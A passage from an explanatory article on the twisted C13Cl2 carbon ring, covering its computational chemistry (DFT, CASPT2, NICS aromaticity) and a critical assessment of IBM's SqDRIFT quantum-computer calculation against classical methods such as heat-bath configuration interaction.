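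To test how much this mismatch matters, the team calculated two related rings with density functional theory (DFT), which finds a molecule's energy from its electron density. C12Cl2 has two six-bond stretches and C14Cl2 has two seven-bond stretches. DFT predicted that both rings are exactly flat, and a vibrational check confirmed that the flat shapes are stable. The same method gives C13Cl2 a twist of 37.3°, well above the CASPT2 figure. If DFT generally exaggerates twisting, the flat results for the other two rings are even more convincing.

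However, the test cannot separate the effect of the stretches' lengths from the effect of the number of electrons. By the simple count, a flat C12Cl2 ring has 12 out-of-plane π electrons and 10 in-plane ones, and a flat C14Cl2 ring has 14 and 12. All four numbers are even, so each π system can pair its own electrons without mixing with the other. A neutral ring of this type with an odd number of carbons always has stretches of unequal length and an odd number of electrons in each π system.

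C12Cl2 is the more informative of the two because both of its stretches favour perpendicular ends. If that preference were enough to twist the ring, C12Cl2 should twist at least as readily as C13Cl2. But C12Cl2 is flat, which suggests that C13Cl2 twists because it has an odd number of electrons in each system.

An odd count is also not enough by itself to make the ring twist. Every isomer of C13Cl2 has 13 out-of-plane and 11 in-plane orbitals, but microscope images showed that two of the isomers are flat. The positions of the chlorines must therefore affect whether twisting lowers the singlet's energy enough to put it below the triplet. Comparable calculations for all six isomers would show in which ones this happens, but the team has not published them.

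### The tight-binding model

The team also used a much simpler tight-binding model, a version of Hückel's theory in which electrons move between neighbouring p orbitals. It includes no explicit repulsion between electrons. The coupling between two neighbouring orbitals depends on the angle χ between them:

$$t = t_0\cos\chi$$

In the half-Möbius basis, tilting the chlorines shifts part of the quarter-turn from the six-bond stretch, where the orbitals turn most, to the seven-bond one. With no chlorine twist, neighbouring orbitals on the six-bond stretch differ by 15° and the coupling is about 97% of its full value. With a twist of 24°, the angle falls to 11° and the coupling rises to about 98%. On the seven-bond stretch, the angle rises from zero to only about 3.4°, which weakens the coupling very little.

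Bending the bonds at the two chlorine-bearing carbons costs energy. With θ for the tilt of each chlorine, assumed equal, the total is

$$E(\theta) = E_\pi(\theta) + k_{\text{bend}}\sin^2\theta$$

where E<sub>π</sub> is the sum of the energies of the 24 π electrons. For the singlet, the electrons fill the twelve lowest orbitals. For the triplet, one electron moves up to the thirteenth.

The result depends largely on k<sub>bend</sub>, the stiffness of the bonds, and δ, which sets how much the couplings on the seven-bond stretch alternate between strong and weak, as they do in a chain of alternating single and triple bonds. The team tried three values of each, in all nine combinations. With δ = 0.1 and k<sub>bend</sub> = t<sub>0</sub>, the singlet's tilt agrees well with the CASPT2 calculation.

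The team chose this combination because it agreed with CASPT2, so the model does not independently predict how far the singlet twists. Its triplet result is more robust, because the triplet is flat for all nine combinations. But the model does not include spin, so its triplet is indistinguishable from a singlet with two unpaired electrons.

An earlier version of the model provided a better test of the quarter-turn. Each stretch could have a straight or a winding basis, giving four combinations: no overall twist, a quarter-turn along one stretch or the other, or a quarter-turn along both, making a half-turn. Only a quarter-turn along the six-bond stretch alone reproduced the main features of the CASPT2 orbital. The half-turn had the lowest energy only when each chlorine tilted by more than about 30°, roughly twice the larger of the two calculated tilts. This counts against a half-turn basis,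 but the model leaves out most of the interactions between electrons.

### How much depends on the method

Different methods give different sizes for the twist, and one gives no twist at all. In *The first “half-Möbius” molecule*, Rzepa reports a calculation with a different version of DFT, r2SCAN-3c, which had reliably reproduced the shapes of even-numbered carbon rings. It predicts a flat C13Cl2, with a twist of 0° rather than the 37° from the other version. The two versions approximate how electrons interact in different ways, and small errors matter when the forms differ in energy by only a few tenths of an eV.

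Rzepa also repeated the CASSCF part of the calculation with a larger basis set. The calculated ring was non-planar, with bonds of alternating length, as in the team's result. CASSCF alone did not reproduce the bonds of about 1.40 Å next to the chlorine-bearing carbons, which Rzepa takes as evidence that the CASPT2 correction is necessary.

Wang and colleagues compared the energies of the two shapes with several methods, using the same pair of DFT structures throughout:

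| Method | Energy of the flat singlet relative to the twisted one |
|---|---|
| Hartree–Fock | +0.53 eV |
| DFT (ωB97X, with a correction for dispersion forces) | +0.25 eV |
| MP2 | −0.69 eV |
| CCSD | +0.50 eV |
| CCSD(T) | +0.21 eV |

MP2 applies second-order perturbation theory to a single determinant. It is the only method in the table that favours the flat ring and the least suitable, since its corrections become far too large when occupied and empty orbitals lie close in energy. CCSD starts from one determinant and includes the effects of moving one or two electrons at a time to other orbitals. CCSD(T) adds an estimate for three electrons and is usually the most accurate of the five. Its value is close to the 0.26 eV from CASPT2, but the estimate for three electrons alone changes the result by 0.30 eV, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

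Using CCSD(T), Wang's group found that the triplet lies 0.84 eV above the singlet when kept in the twisted shape. The team's value of 0.44 eV is for a triplet allowed to flatten, so the two results do not conflict.

The two groups disagree about the flat singlet. The team finds a state with two half-filled orbitals, while Wang's group calculates a singlet with its electrons paired and reports that such a state is the lowest at every shape they examined, including the triplet's flat shape. Twisting could still lower the energy in the same general way, because buckling would mix the in-plane and out-of-plane orbitals in either case. But if Wang's group is right, the flat state would not be the simple mixture of two helical configurations in the model above.

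The calculations strongly support the conclusions that the singlet is twisted and that its electrons cause the twist, because the ring still twists when the molecule is isolated from the salt and when hydrogen replaces the chlorine. The angle of the twist is less certain. The active space is probably large enough to describe the orbital seen with the microscope, since a calculation with 32 electrons, run partly on a quantum processor, gives a similar orbital.

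### Does the ring become more aromatic?

A magnetic field perpendicular to a ring makes the ring's electrons circulate. This current weakens the field at the centre of an aromatic ring and strengthens it at the centre of an antiaromatic ring. Chemists estimate the effect by calculating the nucleus-independent chemical shift (NICS), which is the negative of the magnetic shielding at a point where there is no atom. Negative values indicate aromaticity and positive values antiaromaticity. The team used the perpendicular component of the shift 2 Å from the ring's centre, in parts per million (ppm).

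For isolated molecules, the team calculated 6.2 ppm for the flat triplet, 3.3 ppm for the flat singlet and −3.7 ppm for the twisted singlet. By this measure, twisting changes the singlet from weakly antiaromatic to weakly aromatic. An ordinary ring with 24 π electrons should be strongly antiaromatic, and a Möbius ring with 24 should be strongly aromatic. The team argues that C13Cl2 shows neither strong effect because its topology lies between the two. Opposing currents that cancel can also produce a value close to zero, so such a value is weak evidence for any particular topology.

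The values are also very sensitive to the molecule's exact shape. With the shape calculated for the salt surface, the twisted singlet becomes weakly antiaromatic, although its twist differs by less than half a degree. When the team calculated the triplet in the singlet's twisted shape, its NICS was very similar to the singlet's. Baird's rule, the usual one for triplets, reverses the rule for singlets, so the two values should have differed. The team suggests that the rule may not apply to this molecule.

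Chemistry World describes C13Cl2 as the first molecule to become more aromatic as it becomes less symmetric. The change from 3.3 to −3.7 ppm fits that description, but the team points out that cyclobutadiene also becomes less antiaromatic when it distorts from a square to a rectangle. The crossing from antiaromatic to aromatic might be new, although the calculated value does not make that crossing on salt, the only place where anyone has made C13Cl2.

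The claim also depends on which flat singlet is the starting point. For the closed-shell arrangement with 14 and 10 electrons, the team's early calculation gave −26.9 ppm, which is strongly aromatic. Starting from that state, the ring would lose most of its aromaticity as it twisted, and the ring currents that Wang's group calculated are consistent with this.

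## The calculation run on a quantum computer

The CASSCF and CASPT2 calculations treat 12 of the molecule's electrons explicitly. When a state needs several determinants, its calculated orbitals can change as more electrons enter the active space, so Rončević and colleagues checked their result with 32 electrons. They ran one step of this larger calculation on an IBM quantum processor. The larger calculation covers only the twisted singlet and its negative ion, so it does not show how much twisting lowers the ring's energy.

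The 32 electrons are the 24 π electrons of the carbon ring and four from each chlorine atom, which mix with them. They share 36 orbitals. Sixteen electrons have each direction of spin, so the number of determinants is

$$\binom{36}{16}^2 = 7{,}307{,}872{,}110^2 \approx 5.3\times10^{19}$$

This is about 60 trillion times the number of determinants in the (12,12) space. Storing one eight-byte weight for each determinant would take more than 400 million terabytes. The negative ion has one more electron and about 6.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> determinants.

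A practical calculation on this scale has to leave out nearly all of the determinants. On ordinary computers, selected configuration interaction does this by estimating which determinants matter most and solving the problem using only those. The team's algorithm, SqDRIFT, also solves the problem with a subset, but it selects the determinants using measurements from a quantum processor.

### Qubits and determinants

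A qubit is a physical system with two states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. In IBM's processors, it is a small superconducting circuit. Unlike an ordinary bit, which is either 0 or 1, a qubit can be in any combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². The joint state of n qubits is a weighted sum of all 2<sup>n</sup> strings of zeros and ones. Measuring them gives one of these strings at random, with a probability equal to the squared magnitude of its weight.

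Gates change these weights. Each gate acts on one or two qubits, and a two-qubit gate can make the value of one qubit depend on the other. A sequence of gates is a circuit, and its depth is the number of layers of gates that must run one after another. Every gate has a small chance of error, so deeper circuits give less reliable results.

A determinant can be written as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each spin-orbital, which is one of the two places in an orbital. The 1928 Jordan–Wigner mapping assigns one qubit to each spin-orbital, so 36 orbitals need 72 qubits. A simple starting determinant for the neutral molecule has 16 ones and 20 zeros for the spin-up electrons, followed by the same string for the spin-down electrons. Measuring all 72 qubits gives a determinant directly.

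The mapping also has to reproduce the change of sign when two electrons swap, since qubits have no such rule. The operator that removes an electron from spin-orbital j becomes

$$a_j = Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_{j-1}\,\frac{X_j+iY_j}{2}$$

where X, Y and Z are the standard one-qubit operators known as Pauli matrices. The last factor turns a 1 on qubit j into a 0. Each Z multiplies the result by −1 if its qubit is 1, so the overall sign depends on whether the number of electrons earlier in the list is even or odd.

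The disadvantage is that moving an electron between spin-orbitals far apart in the list involves all the qubits between them, which makes the circuit deeper. In *Quantum chemistry with provable convergence via randomized sample-based Krylov quantum diagonalization*, the paper that introduced SqDRIFT, Piccinelli, Baiardi and colleagues (2025) reduce the depth by reordering the list for each circuit.

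### Building the random circuits

Each circuit starts from a reference determinant, which for neutral C13Cl2 is the lowest-energy one with all its electrons paired. The gates then approximate how this state would change over a time t:

$$|\psi(t)\rangle = e^{-iHt}\,|\sigma_0\rangle$$

Here H is the energy operator, σ<sub>0</sub> is the reference determinant, and the units make ħ equal to 1. After a short time t, another determinant σ has a weight of about −it⟨σ|H|σ<sub>0</sub>⟩. The state therefore spreads first to determinants that interact strongly with the reference, which are also likely to matter in the ground state. Rončević and colleagues used times of 1, 2 and 3 atomic units, or about 24, 48 and 73 attoseconds.

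For this active space, H is a sum of 222,814 terms. The usual method, Trotterization, divides the time evolution into short steps and applies every term in each step, which would make the circuits far too deep for current hardware. Even a more compact circuit designed for today's processors would have had a two-qubit depth of 286, which the team considered too deep.

Campbell (2018), in *A random compiler for fast Hamiltonian simulation*, proposed drawing terms at random instead. To use this method, called qDRIFT, write the energy operator as

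$$H=\sum_k c_k h_k, \qquad \lambda=\sum_k c_k$$

where the coefficients c<sub>k</sub> are positive and each h<sub>k</sub> has a largest eigenvalue of size 1. For each of N positions in the circuit, a classical computer draws a term with probability c<sub>k</sub>/λ. The circuit applies every drawn term for the same time, λt/N. On average, term k acts for a total time of

$$\frac{N c_k}{\lambda}\times\frac{\lambda t}{N}=c_k t$$

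as exact evolution requires. The error is proportional to λ²t²/N at most and does not depend on how many terms H contains.

The supplement to the C13Cl2 paper instead gives the probabilities as proportional to the squares of the coefficients. This may be a slip, since the IBM group's other papers on SqDRIFT use the coefficients themselves. Either rule produces valid determinants, but squaring would favour the largest terms more strongly.

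Most drawn terms move one or two electrons, so the team calls them excitations. Suppose a term moves two electrons from one pair of spin-orbitals to another, empty pair. If it acts for a time τ, those four qubits change as follows:

$$|1100\rangle \;\to\; \cos\tau\,|1100\rangle - i\sin\tau\,|0011\rangle$$

An excitation can turn one determinant into a combination of two, and each further excitation can at most double the number. Without noise, a circuit with five excitations therefore reaches at most 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 determinants, and one with 15 reaches at most 32,768. Many circuits reach fewer, because some of the drawn terms have no effect, such as those that would remove an electron from an empty spin-orbital. SqDRIFT covers more determinants by running many different circuits.

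### From samples to a wave function

Excitations move electrons without changing their number, so an error-free circuit always gives a string with the right number of ones. The team discarded all other strings as products of noise. This test detects any single wrong digit but misses two errors that cancel, such as one missing electron and one extra. If the team counted each spin direction separately, about one in 88 completely random 72-digit strings would pass.

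A classical computer then splits each remaining string into its spin-up and spin-down halves and pairs every distinct spin-up half with every distinct spin-down half. Since 4,472 halves of each kind give about 20 million determinants, Rončević and colleagues could build subspaces of up to that size from batches of no more than 5,000 samples. At most 5,000 of the determinants in such a subspace are strings from the batch itself, and the rest are new combinations of their halves.

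The computer next calculates the matrix

$$H_{ij}=\langle\sigma_i|H|\sigma_j\rangle$$

for the selected determinants and finds its lowest eigenvalue, which is the energy. The corresponding eigenvector gives each determinant's weight in the wave function. How often a determinant appeared in the measurements does not affect its weight.

The final wave function in this calculation is a list of determinants and weights on a classical computer, and it leaves out almost all of the exponentially large space of states. IBM Research writes that quantum algorithms represent that space directly in qubits, "rather than compressing or approximating" it, which is misleading for this calculation.

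Since the measured frequencies do not matter, the circuits do not have to reproduce the ground state. Piccinelli and colleagues argue that sampling from the exact ground state would waste samples. In naphthalene, one of their test molecules, a single determinant has 81% of the ground state's weight, so about four in five samples would be the same string. Finding a rare determinant of probability p takes about 1/p samples. If M important determinants were all equally likely, finding them all would take only about M ln M samples. In simulations of naphthalene, SqDRIFT with enough excitations gave much more accurate energies than the same number of samples from the exact ground state.

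The selection can also mix spin states. A singlet with two unpaired electrons needs two determinants of equal weight, one with the spins up and down and the other with them reversed. If the subspace contains only one of the two, the calculation cannot separate the singlet from a triplet. Pairing the halves supplies most of the missing partners, but not necessarily all. *Spin-adapted sample-based quantum diagonalization with randomized time evolution* (Barison, Piccinelli and colleagues, 2026) later added a step that supplies the rest. In its test on a manganese complex, the singlet computed with the older method contained less than 0.1% of the wrong spin state. The mixing is probably small in twisted C13Cl2 too, because the triplet is well above the singlet in energy at that shape.

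#### The extended version

Extended SqDRIFT adds another classical step. The computer keeps the determinants whose coefficients exceed a threshold, generates every determinant that can be reached from one of them by moving one or two electrons, and solves the problem again in the larger subspace. A single determinant with 16 electrons of each spin in 36 orbitals has 640 single excitations and 148,000 double excitations, so even a short list can grow very quickly. The quantum processor contributes to this expansion only through its samples, which determined the starting list.

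### What the convergence guarantee requires

Piccinelli and colleagues prove that SqDRIFT finds the important determinants with high probability under certain conditions. The ground state must be concentrated, meaning that nearly all its weight lies in L determinants, where L grows no faster than a power of the number of qubits. Each of these determinants must have a weight of at least β. The reference determinant must have a substantial weight in the ground state, and the circuits must contain enough terms to approximate the time evolution well.

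Time evolution helps because a suitable combination of the states at several different times comes close to the ground state. If a determinant has a large weight in that combination, it must have a reasonable weight in at least one of the separate states, where a measurement can find it. For R random circuits with S samples each, the probability of missing any of the L determinants is at most

$$p_{\text{fail}}\le L\Big[(1-\delta)(1-p)^S+\delta\Big]^R, \qquad p=\left(\frac{|\gamma_0|\sqrt{\beta}}{d}-\varepsilon\right)^2$$

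Here |γ<sub>0</sub>|² is the reference's weight in the ground state, d is the number of evolution times, and ε is a limit on the error from using random terms. A circuit exceeds that limit with a probability of at most δ. The full theorem also reduces β slightly to allow for other errors. A circuit within the limit misses a given determinant in all S samples with a probability of at most (1 − p)<sup>S</sup>. Circuits that exceed the limit are counted as misses. Raising the bracket to the power R extends the bound to all the circuits, and multiplying by L extends it to all the determinants.

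The reference condition probably holds for the twisted singlet, since Wang and colleagues' (12,12) calculation gave one determinant about 61% of the weight. Concentration is harder to check because an exact test would need the full solution. The requirement on circuit length is the main problem. For n qubits,

$$\varepsilon=(d-1)\lambda t\left[\frac{(d-1)\lambda t}{N}+\sqrt{\frac{11\ln(2^{n+1}/\delta)}{N}}\right]$$

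The guarantee is useful only if ε is smaller than |γ<sub>0</sub>|√β/d. With 72 qubits, three evolution times and the most favourable values for everything else, this requires N to exceed about 49,000. The C13Cl2 circuits had between 5 and 15 terms.

Such bounds describe the worst case, and Piccinelli and colleagues note that they can overestimate real errors by orders of magnitude. Rončević and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee strictly needs many terms, and rely instead on the observation that short circuits have worked in practice. In noise-free simulations of naphthalene, 25 excitations were enough to reach a common standard of chemical accuracy, an energy within 0.04 electronvolts (eV) of the exact value.

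Naphthalene is a much easier test, however. Its active space has only 63,504 determinants, and SqDRIFT used about 40,000 of them to reach this accuracy. For C13Cl2, the largest subspace contained fewer than one in two trillion of the determinants in its active space.

The variational principle provides a simpler check that doesn't depend on circuit length. The lowest energy in a subspace can never be below the exact lowest energy for the whole active space, and adding determinants can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The lower of two such energies for the same active space is therefore closer to the exact value, even if noise helped choose the determinants. The principle does not show how far either energy is from the exact value.

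### The run on ibm_kingston

The team ran the circuits on ibm_kingston, a processor of IBM's Heron family with 156 qubits. IBM (2025) had made it available in April 2025. For each of the two species, the neutral molecule and the negative ion, the run consisted of:

- circuits with 5, 10 or 15 excitations
- three evolution times for each number of excitations
- 500 random circuits for each combination, or 4,500 in total
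- 1,024 measurements of each circuit, or about 4.6 million samples

The 4,500 circuits for one species used 45,000 random draws in total, far fewer than the 222,814 terms in the energy operator. No single circuit came close to simulating the molecule's electrons faithfully. Without noise, the 1,500 circuits with five excitations could have reached at most 48,000 different determinants, so most of their 1.5 million samples must have been repeats or errors.

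The processor's median error was 0.21% for a two-qubit gate and 0.85% for reading out a qubit. At that readout error rate, all 72 digits would be correct in about 54% of samples, even if the gates made no errors.

Gate errors add up quickly as circuits grow. In tests on coronene, a flat molecule of fused carbon rings, Piccinelli and colleagues used an average of 60 two-qubit gates for five excitations and 2,089 for 25. At ibm_kingston's median error rate, a 60-gate circuit would run without a gate error about 88% of the time, and a 2,089-gate circuit about 1% of the time.

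Noise can occasionally help by producing useful determinants that a short circuit would not reach. Piccinelli and colleagues saw signs of this in naphthalene but do not expect it in larger molecules, where the number of irrelevant determinants grows exponentially.

The classical part of the C13Cl2 calculation needed comparatively little computation. The largest diagonalizations, with about 20 million determinants, took around ten minutes on up to 30 processor cores.

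### The calculated energies

Rončević and colleagues report these total energies, from which one can calculate the molecule's electron affinity, the energy it releases when it gains an electron:

| Method | Neutral molecule (eV) | Negative ion (eV) | Electron affinity (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartree–Fock | −38475.67 | −38478.69 | 3.02 |
| SqDRIFT | −38481.24 | −38482.29 | 1.05 |
| Extended SqDRIFT | −38482.192 | −38484.405 | 2.21 |
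| CASPT2 | – | – | 2.1 |

SqDRIFT gave the neutral molecule an energy 5.57 eV below that of the single Hartree–Fock determinant, which shows that the samples contained many useful determinants. The extended version lowered the energy by a further 0.95 eV, more than 20 times the usual standard of chemical accuracy, so the sampled subspace was still far from complete. The extended energy is itself an upper bound on the exact energy.

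For both species, circuits with five excitations gave a lower energy than circuits with ten. In theory, longer circuits should approximate the time evolution better and find more of the important determinants, so noise probably explains the result. The coronene tests showed the same trend on ibm_aachen, a processor of the same Heron revision as ibm_kingston, but in noise-free simulations of naphthalene, longer circuits gave better energies.

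The coronene tests also suggest how large the remaining error might be. Coronene is a smaller problem than C13Cl2, with an active space of 24 electrons in 24 orbitals that needs 48 qubits. The best SqDRIFT energy on ibm_aachen was still about 1.6 eV above Piccinelli and colleagues' best estimate of the exact energy. A newer processor and an improved procedure later reduced the error considerably.

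#### The electron affinity

The electron affinity is the difference between two large energies, so it is accurate only if the errors in the two are similar. The errors probably differed here. Plain SqDRIFT lowered the energy of the neutral molecule by 5.57 eV but that of the ion by only 3.60 eV, which reduced the affinity from 3.02 eV to 1.05 eV, half the CASPT2 value. The variational principle sets an upper limit on each energy but no limit on the difference between them.

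The extended version corrects most of the imbalance. It lowers the ion's energy by another 2.12 eV, more than twice the improvement for the neutral molecule, and gives an electron affinity of 2.21 eV. This is close to the 2.1 eV from CASPT2, but the agreement depends mostly on the classical expansion.

The calculated affinity also depends on the thresholds for that expansion. The team kept determinants with coefficients above 0.001 for the neutral molecule and above 0.0005 for the ion. The lower threshold includes more determinants for the ion, which can only lower its energy and raise the affinity. Repeating both calculations with the same threshold would show how much the difference in thresholds affects the affinity.

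CASPT2 is also not an exact reference. It treats fewer electrons explicitly than SqDRIFT does, but it estimates the effect of the orbitals outside its active space, an effect SqDRIFT leaves out. The two methods therefore don't calculate quite the same quantity, and some of the agreement may come from errors that cancel. There is also no measured electron affinity to compare them with. The resonance at about 1 volt in the microscope isn't a direct measurement of it, because the resonance depends on the salt film, nearby charges and the energy of electrons in the gold as well as on the molecule.

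### The quantum-computed Dyson orbital

The Dyson orbital, the overlap between the molecule's wave functions before and after it gains an electron, is the part of the calculation most closely connected to the microscope images. The classical diagonalizations give both wave functions as lists of determinants σ and coefficients C. The contribution of each molecular orbital μ is then

$$d_\mu=\sum_{i,j}\big(C_i^{\text{neutral}}\big)^*\,C_j^{\text{anion}}\,\langle a_\mu^\dagger\sigma_i^{\text{neutral}}\,|\,\sigma_j^{\text{anion}}\rangle$$

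For each pair of determinants, the computer adds an electron in orbital μ to the neutral molecule's determinant and calculates the overlap of the result with the ion's determinant. Rončević and colleagues optimized the orbitals separately for the two species, so an orbital of one overlaps partly with several orbitals of the other. The overlap for each pair is therefore the determinant of a matrix of these orbital overlaps. If both species used the same orbitals, the overlap for a pair would be 1 or −1 when the occupied spin-orbitals matched exactly, and 0 otherwise.

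Two lists of 20 million entries would give 400 trillion pairs for every orbital. To reduce the work, the team ignored coefficients smaller than 0.001. The squares of the coefficients in each list add up to 1, so at most a million of them can be above this limit. The team reports that omitting the smaller ones made a negligible difference to the Dyson orbital.

The resulting orbital has the same twisted shape as the one from CASSCF, which used 12 electrons for the neutral molecule and 13 for the ion. Rončević and colleagues found no substantial changes and concluded that the (12,12) active space is large enough to describe the molecule. They show the two orbitals side by side, but calculating the overlap between them would test their similarity more precisely.

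The two calculations are less independent than their difference in size suggests. The orbitals in the 36-orbital calculation came from a CASSCF calculation with 12 electrons in 12 orbitals, and SqDRIFT changed only the weights of the determinants. If one determinant dominates each wave function, the Dyson orbital will look much like the orbital that the extra electron occupies in the ion, which CASSCF had already determined. The larger calculation could still have revealed a strong contribution from other orbitals, but it did not, which supports the smaller active space.

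The team computed the Dyson orbital with plain SqDRIFT, not the extended version, using five excitations per circuit. The same set of runs gave an electron affinity of only 1.05 eV, so an orbital can have a convincing shape even when the energies are poor. The shape depends mainly on the determinants with the largest coefficients, while the energy also depends on the combined effect of many determinants with small coefficients. The match with CASSCF is therefore good evidence for the orbital's general form but little evidence that the rest of the wave function is accurate.

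IBM illustrated its announcement with this orbital, and IBM Research shows a microscope image beside a simulated one made with the quantum computer. The *Science* paper's comparison with the microscope image uses the conventionally calculated orbital.

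## Whether the quantum computer was needed

IBM said in its announcement that understanding C13Cl2 required "a high fidelity quantum computing simulation", which produced insight that "would otherwise have remained out of reach". Oxford and Regensburg also call the quantum calculations essential to the discovery. The *Science* paper gives them a smaller role. Rončević and colleagues found that the Dyson orbital did not change substantially when they increased the number of electrons in the calculation from 12, on an ordinary computer, to 32, with the help of a quantum processor. They concluded that 12 were enough.

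If 12 electrons are enough, the conventional calculation had already described the orbital properly, and the quantum run was a useful check on it but far from essential to the discovery.

### What the team had found before the quantum run

The July 2025 preprint already made the half-Möbius claim. It mentions Baiardi and Tavernelli, two of the later quantum co-authors, only to thank them for discussions. The first paper on SqDRIFT appeared after the preprint, in August 2025.

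Rončević's account to Gizmodo is hard to reconcile with these dates. Gizmodo paraphrases him as saying that the team knew it wasn't "hallucinating" only after reproducing the image with a quantum computer. The calculation may well have made the researchers more confident, but nine of them had already published the claim.

IBM also says that quantum simulation "helped reveal the mechanism" behind the topology, the helical pseudo-Jahn-Teller effect. The main text of the July preprint doesn't mention this effect. The explanation and the quantum calculations were both added to the paper during revision, which may be why IBM connects them. But the quantum runs covered only the twisted singlet and its negative ion. The explanation also requires the energies of the flat singlet and triplet, which come from CASPT2 calculations on ordinary computers.

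SqDRIFT was probably not accurate enough to calculate how much twisting lowers the singlet's energy. The difference is 0.26 electronvolts (eV), whereas the classical extension step changed the SqDRIFT energy of the twisted singlet by 0.95 eV. Errors of this size might cancel between two shapes of the same molecule, but they did not cancel in the electron affinity, which the extension roughly doubled.

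### Exact and approximate calculations

In IBM's announcement, Rončević says that classical computers could "exactly model" 16 electrons a decade ago and can now manage 18, while the quantum computer allowed the team to explore 32. Gizmodo's version omits "exactly", which makes 18 electrons sound like the limit for any calculation on a classical computer.

Chemists can routinely find exact solutions for up to about 18 electrons in 18 orbitals, a space of about 2.4 billion determinants, but the record is much higher. In the October 2026 version of their paper on SqDRIFT, Piccinelli and colleagues cite exact calculations with about 10<sup>15</sup> determinants, ten thousand times the limit they gave in March. Judging by size alone, a supercomputer could therefore solve the space of all 24 π electrons in 24 orbitals, which has about 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> determinants. The 32-electron space, with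 5.3 × 10<sup>19</sup>, is still out of reach.

The quantum calculation did not solve that space exactly either, since it used at most about 20 million determinants before the extension step. Rončević's comparison is therefore between exact calculations on ordinary computers and an approximate calculation on a quantum computer. Approximate methods on ordinary computers can handle far more than 32 electrons. A CCSD(T) calculation on C13Cl2, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, normally includes all 66 valence electrons.

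The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) is another approximate method. It stores the wave function as a chain of small matrices and discards the parts that contribute least. *Machine learning for sample-based quantum diagonalization* (Bonilla Vargas, 2026), a review of sampling methods, cites a DMRG energy for a model of an iron–sulfur cluster from the enzyme nitrogenase, with 114 electrons in 73 orbitals. A calculation using samples from the quantum processor Zuchongzhi 3.1 came within about 0.5 eV of that energy.

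Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was not involved in the work, made the same objection to Gizmodo. He accepted that the team had gone beyond exact classical simulation, but said the relevant question was "did they get any benefit compared to approximate classical simulation?" He also thought the quantum hardware was something of an afterthought in the paper, which he said could be a sign that chemists will soon use quantum computers so routinely that nobody remarks on it.

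Jerry Chow, the director of IBM Quantum, replied to Aaronson's remark about routine use, "That's great—that's the whole point". In his view, increasingly mundane use shows that the hardware has matured into a tool for experts in other fields. He did not answer the question about approximate methods, and routine use does not settle it, because chemists could use a quantum processor every day without getting better results than an ordinary computer would give.

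### The comparison with heat-bath configuration interaction

Piccinelli and colleagues partly answered Aaronson's question in the follow-up paper later in March 2026. They compared SqDRIFT with heat-bath configuration interaction (HCI), the most similar method that runs on ordinary computers.

HCI starts from a short list of determinants and calculates their weights c<sub>i</sub>. It then adds every determinant j that satisfies

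$$|H_{ji}\,c_i| > \epsilon$$

for at least one determinant i already on the list. Here H<sub>ji</sub> is the interaction between the two determinants and ε is a threshold that the user chooses. The computer recalculates the weights and repeats the search until the list stops growing. A lower threshold gives a longer list and a lower energy. The result has the same form as that of SqDRIFT, a list of determinants with their weights, so one can compare lists of the same length directly.

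The follow-up paper covers active spaces of 36, 40 and 50 orbitals, which need 72, 80 and 100 qubits. The subspaces had at most 3,165 × 3,165 (about 10 million) determinants. The 100-qubit circuits ran on ibm_pittsburgh, a newer revision of the Heron processor than the one used for the *Science* paper.

The researchers also changed how they dealt with errors. For the *Science* paper, they had discarded every measured string with the wrong number of electrons. They now repaired such strings through configuration recovery, which first calculates how full each spin-orbital p is in the best wave function so far:

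$$n_p = \sum_x |c_x|^2\, x_p$$

where x<sub>p</sub> is 1 if determinant x has an electron in that spin-orbital and 0 if it doesn't. The computer then flips digits in the faulty strings, preferring those that differ most from n<sub>p</sub>, until the number of electrons is right. The repaired strings give a new wave function and new values of n<sub>p</sub>, and the procedure repeats. The most important determinants carry over from one round to the next.

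With these changes, the 36-orbital energy improved on the one in the *Science* paper and fell below the CASSCF energy for 12 electrons in 12 orbitals. The newer paper reports energies below the CASSCF value only for the new estimates, which suggests that the original run did not produce one. The energies for 40 and 50 orbitals were lower still.

Beating CASSCF is a modest achievement here. The (12,12) space has 924 possible halves for each spin direction, and the SqDRIFT subspace had room for 3,165. If both calculations use the same orbitals, as they did for the *Science* paper, including all 924 would guarantee an energy at least as low as CASSCF's.

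HCI is a much harder test for SqDRIFT. With a subspace of the same size, HCI gave lower energies than SqDRIFT, and by the variational principle lower energies are closer to the exact values. Piccinelli and colleagues describe HCI calculations for 40 and 50 orbitals but not for the 36 used in the *Science* paper, so a direct comparison in that active space is still missing.

HCI handled larger active spaces of the same molecule, so the statement in the supplement to the *Science* paper that the 36-orbital space is "beyond the reach of conventional approaches" is true of CASSCF but not of HCI. HCI also produces a list of determinants and weights, from which the team could have calculated a Dyson orbital with the same formula to check the 12-electron result without a quantum processor.

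Even the SqDRIFT energies in the follow-up relied partly on the classical extension step. Piccinelli and colleagues say the step was needed because current hardware is limited, and argue that it builds on determinants the quantum samples had already identified. A simple control would be to extend an equally long list of determinants chosen by a classical rule. If that gave an equally low energy, the quantum samples would have contributed nothing. The paper does not include this test.

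### The case for future improvement

Piccinelli and colleagues expect SqDRIFT to improve as processors become less noisy and can run circuits with more excitations. The 36-orbital result partly supports this. But the team changed both the processor and the treatment of errors, so the improvement may come as much from better classical processing as from better hardware.

Another argument for the quantum computer is that going from 72 to 100 qubits gave a lower energy with the same number of circuits, similar circuit depths and a subspace of the same size. This shows that the processors can run larger problems, which is a technical advance. However, a larger active space contains all the determinants of a smaller one, so it should give a lower energy with any reasonable method. The classical energies also fell as the active space grew.

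A subspace of fixed size also covers a rapidly shrinking share of the determinants as orbitals are added. With the number of electrons still at 32, going from 36 to 50 orbitals would multiply the number of determinants by about 450,000, to 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Ten million determinants may still be enough if the wave function is concentrated in relatively few, but HCI benefits from that concentration in the same way.

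SqDRIFT's convergence guarantee is a stronger argument for using the quantum computer. Piccinelli and colleagues point out that classical selection rules have no such guarantee in advance. HCI approaches the exact energy as its threshold goes to zero, but no comparable theorem bounds how much computation this takes. The advantage is theoretical for now, because the C13Cl2 circuits were far too short for the guarantee to apply.

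They also suggest running SqDRIFT repeatedly, starting each run from the most important determinants of the previous one. So far, every circuit has started from a single determinant. HCI already updates its list of determinants in this way, which may partly explain its lead.

### Simulating the circuits on an ordinary computer

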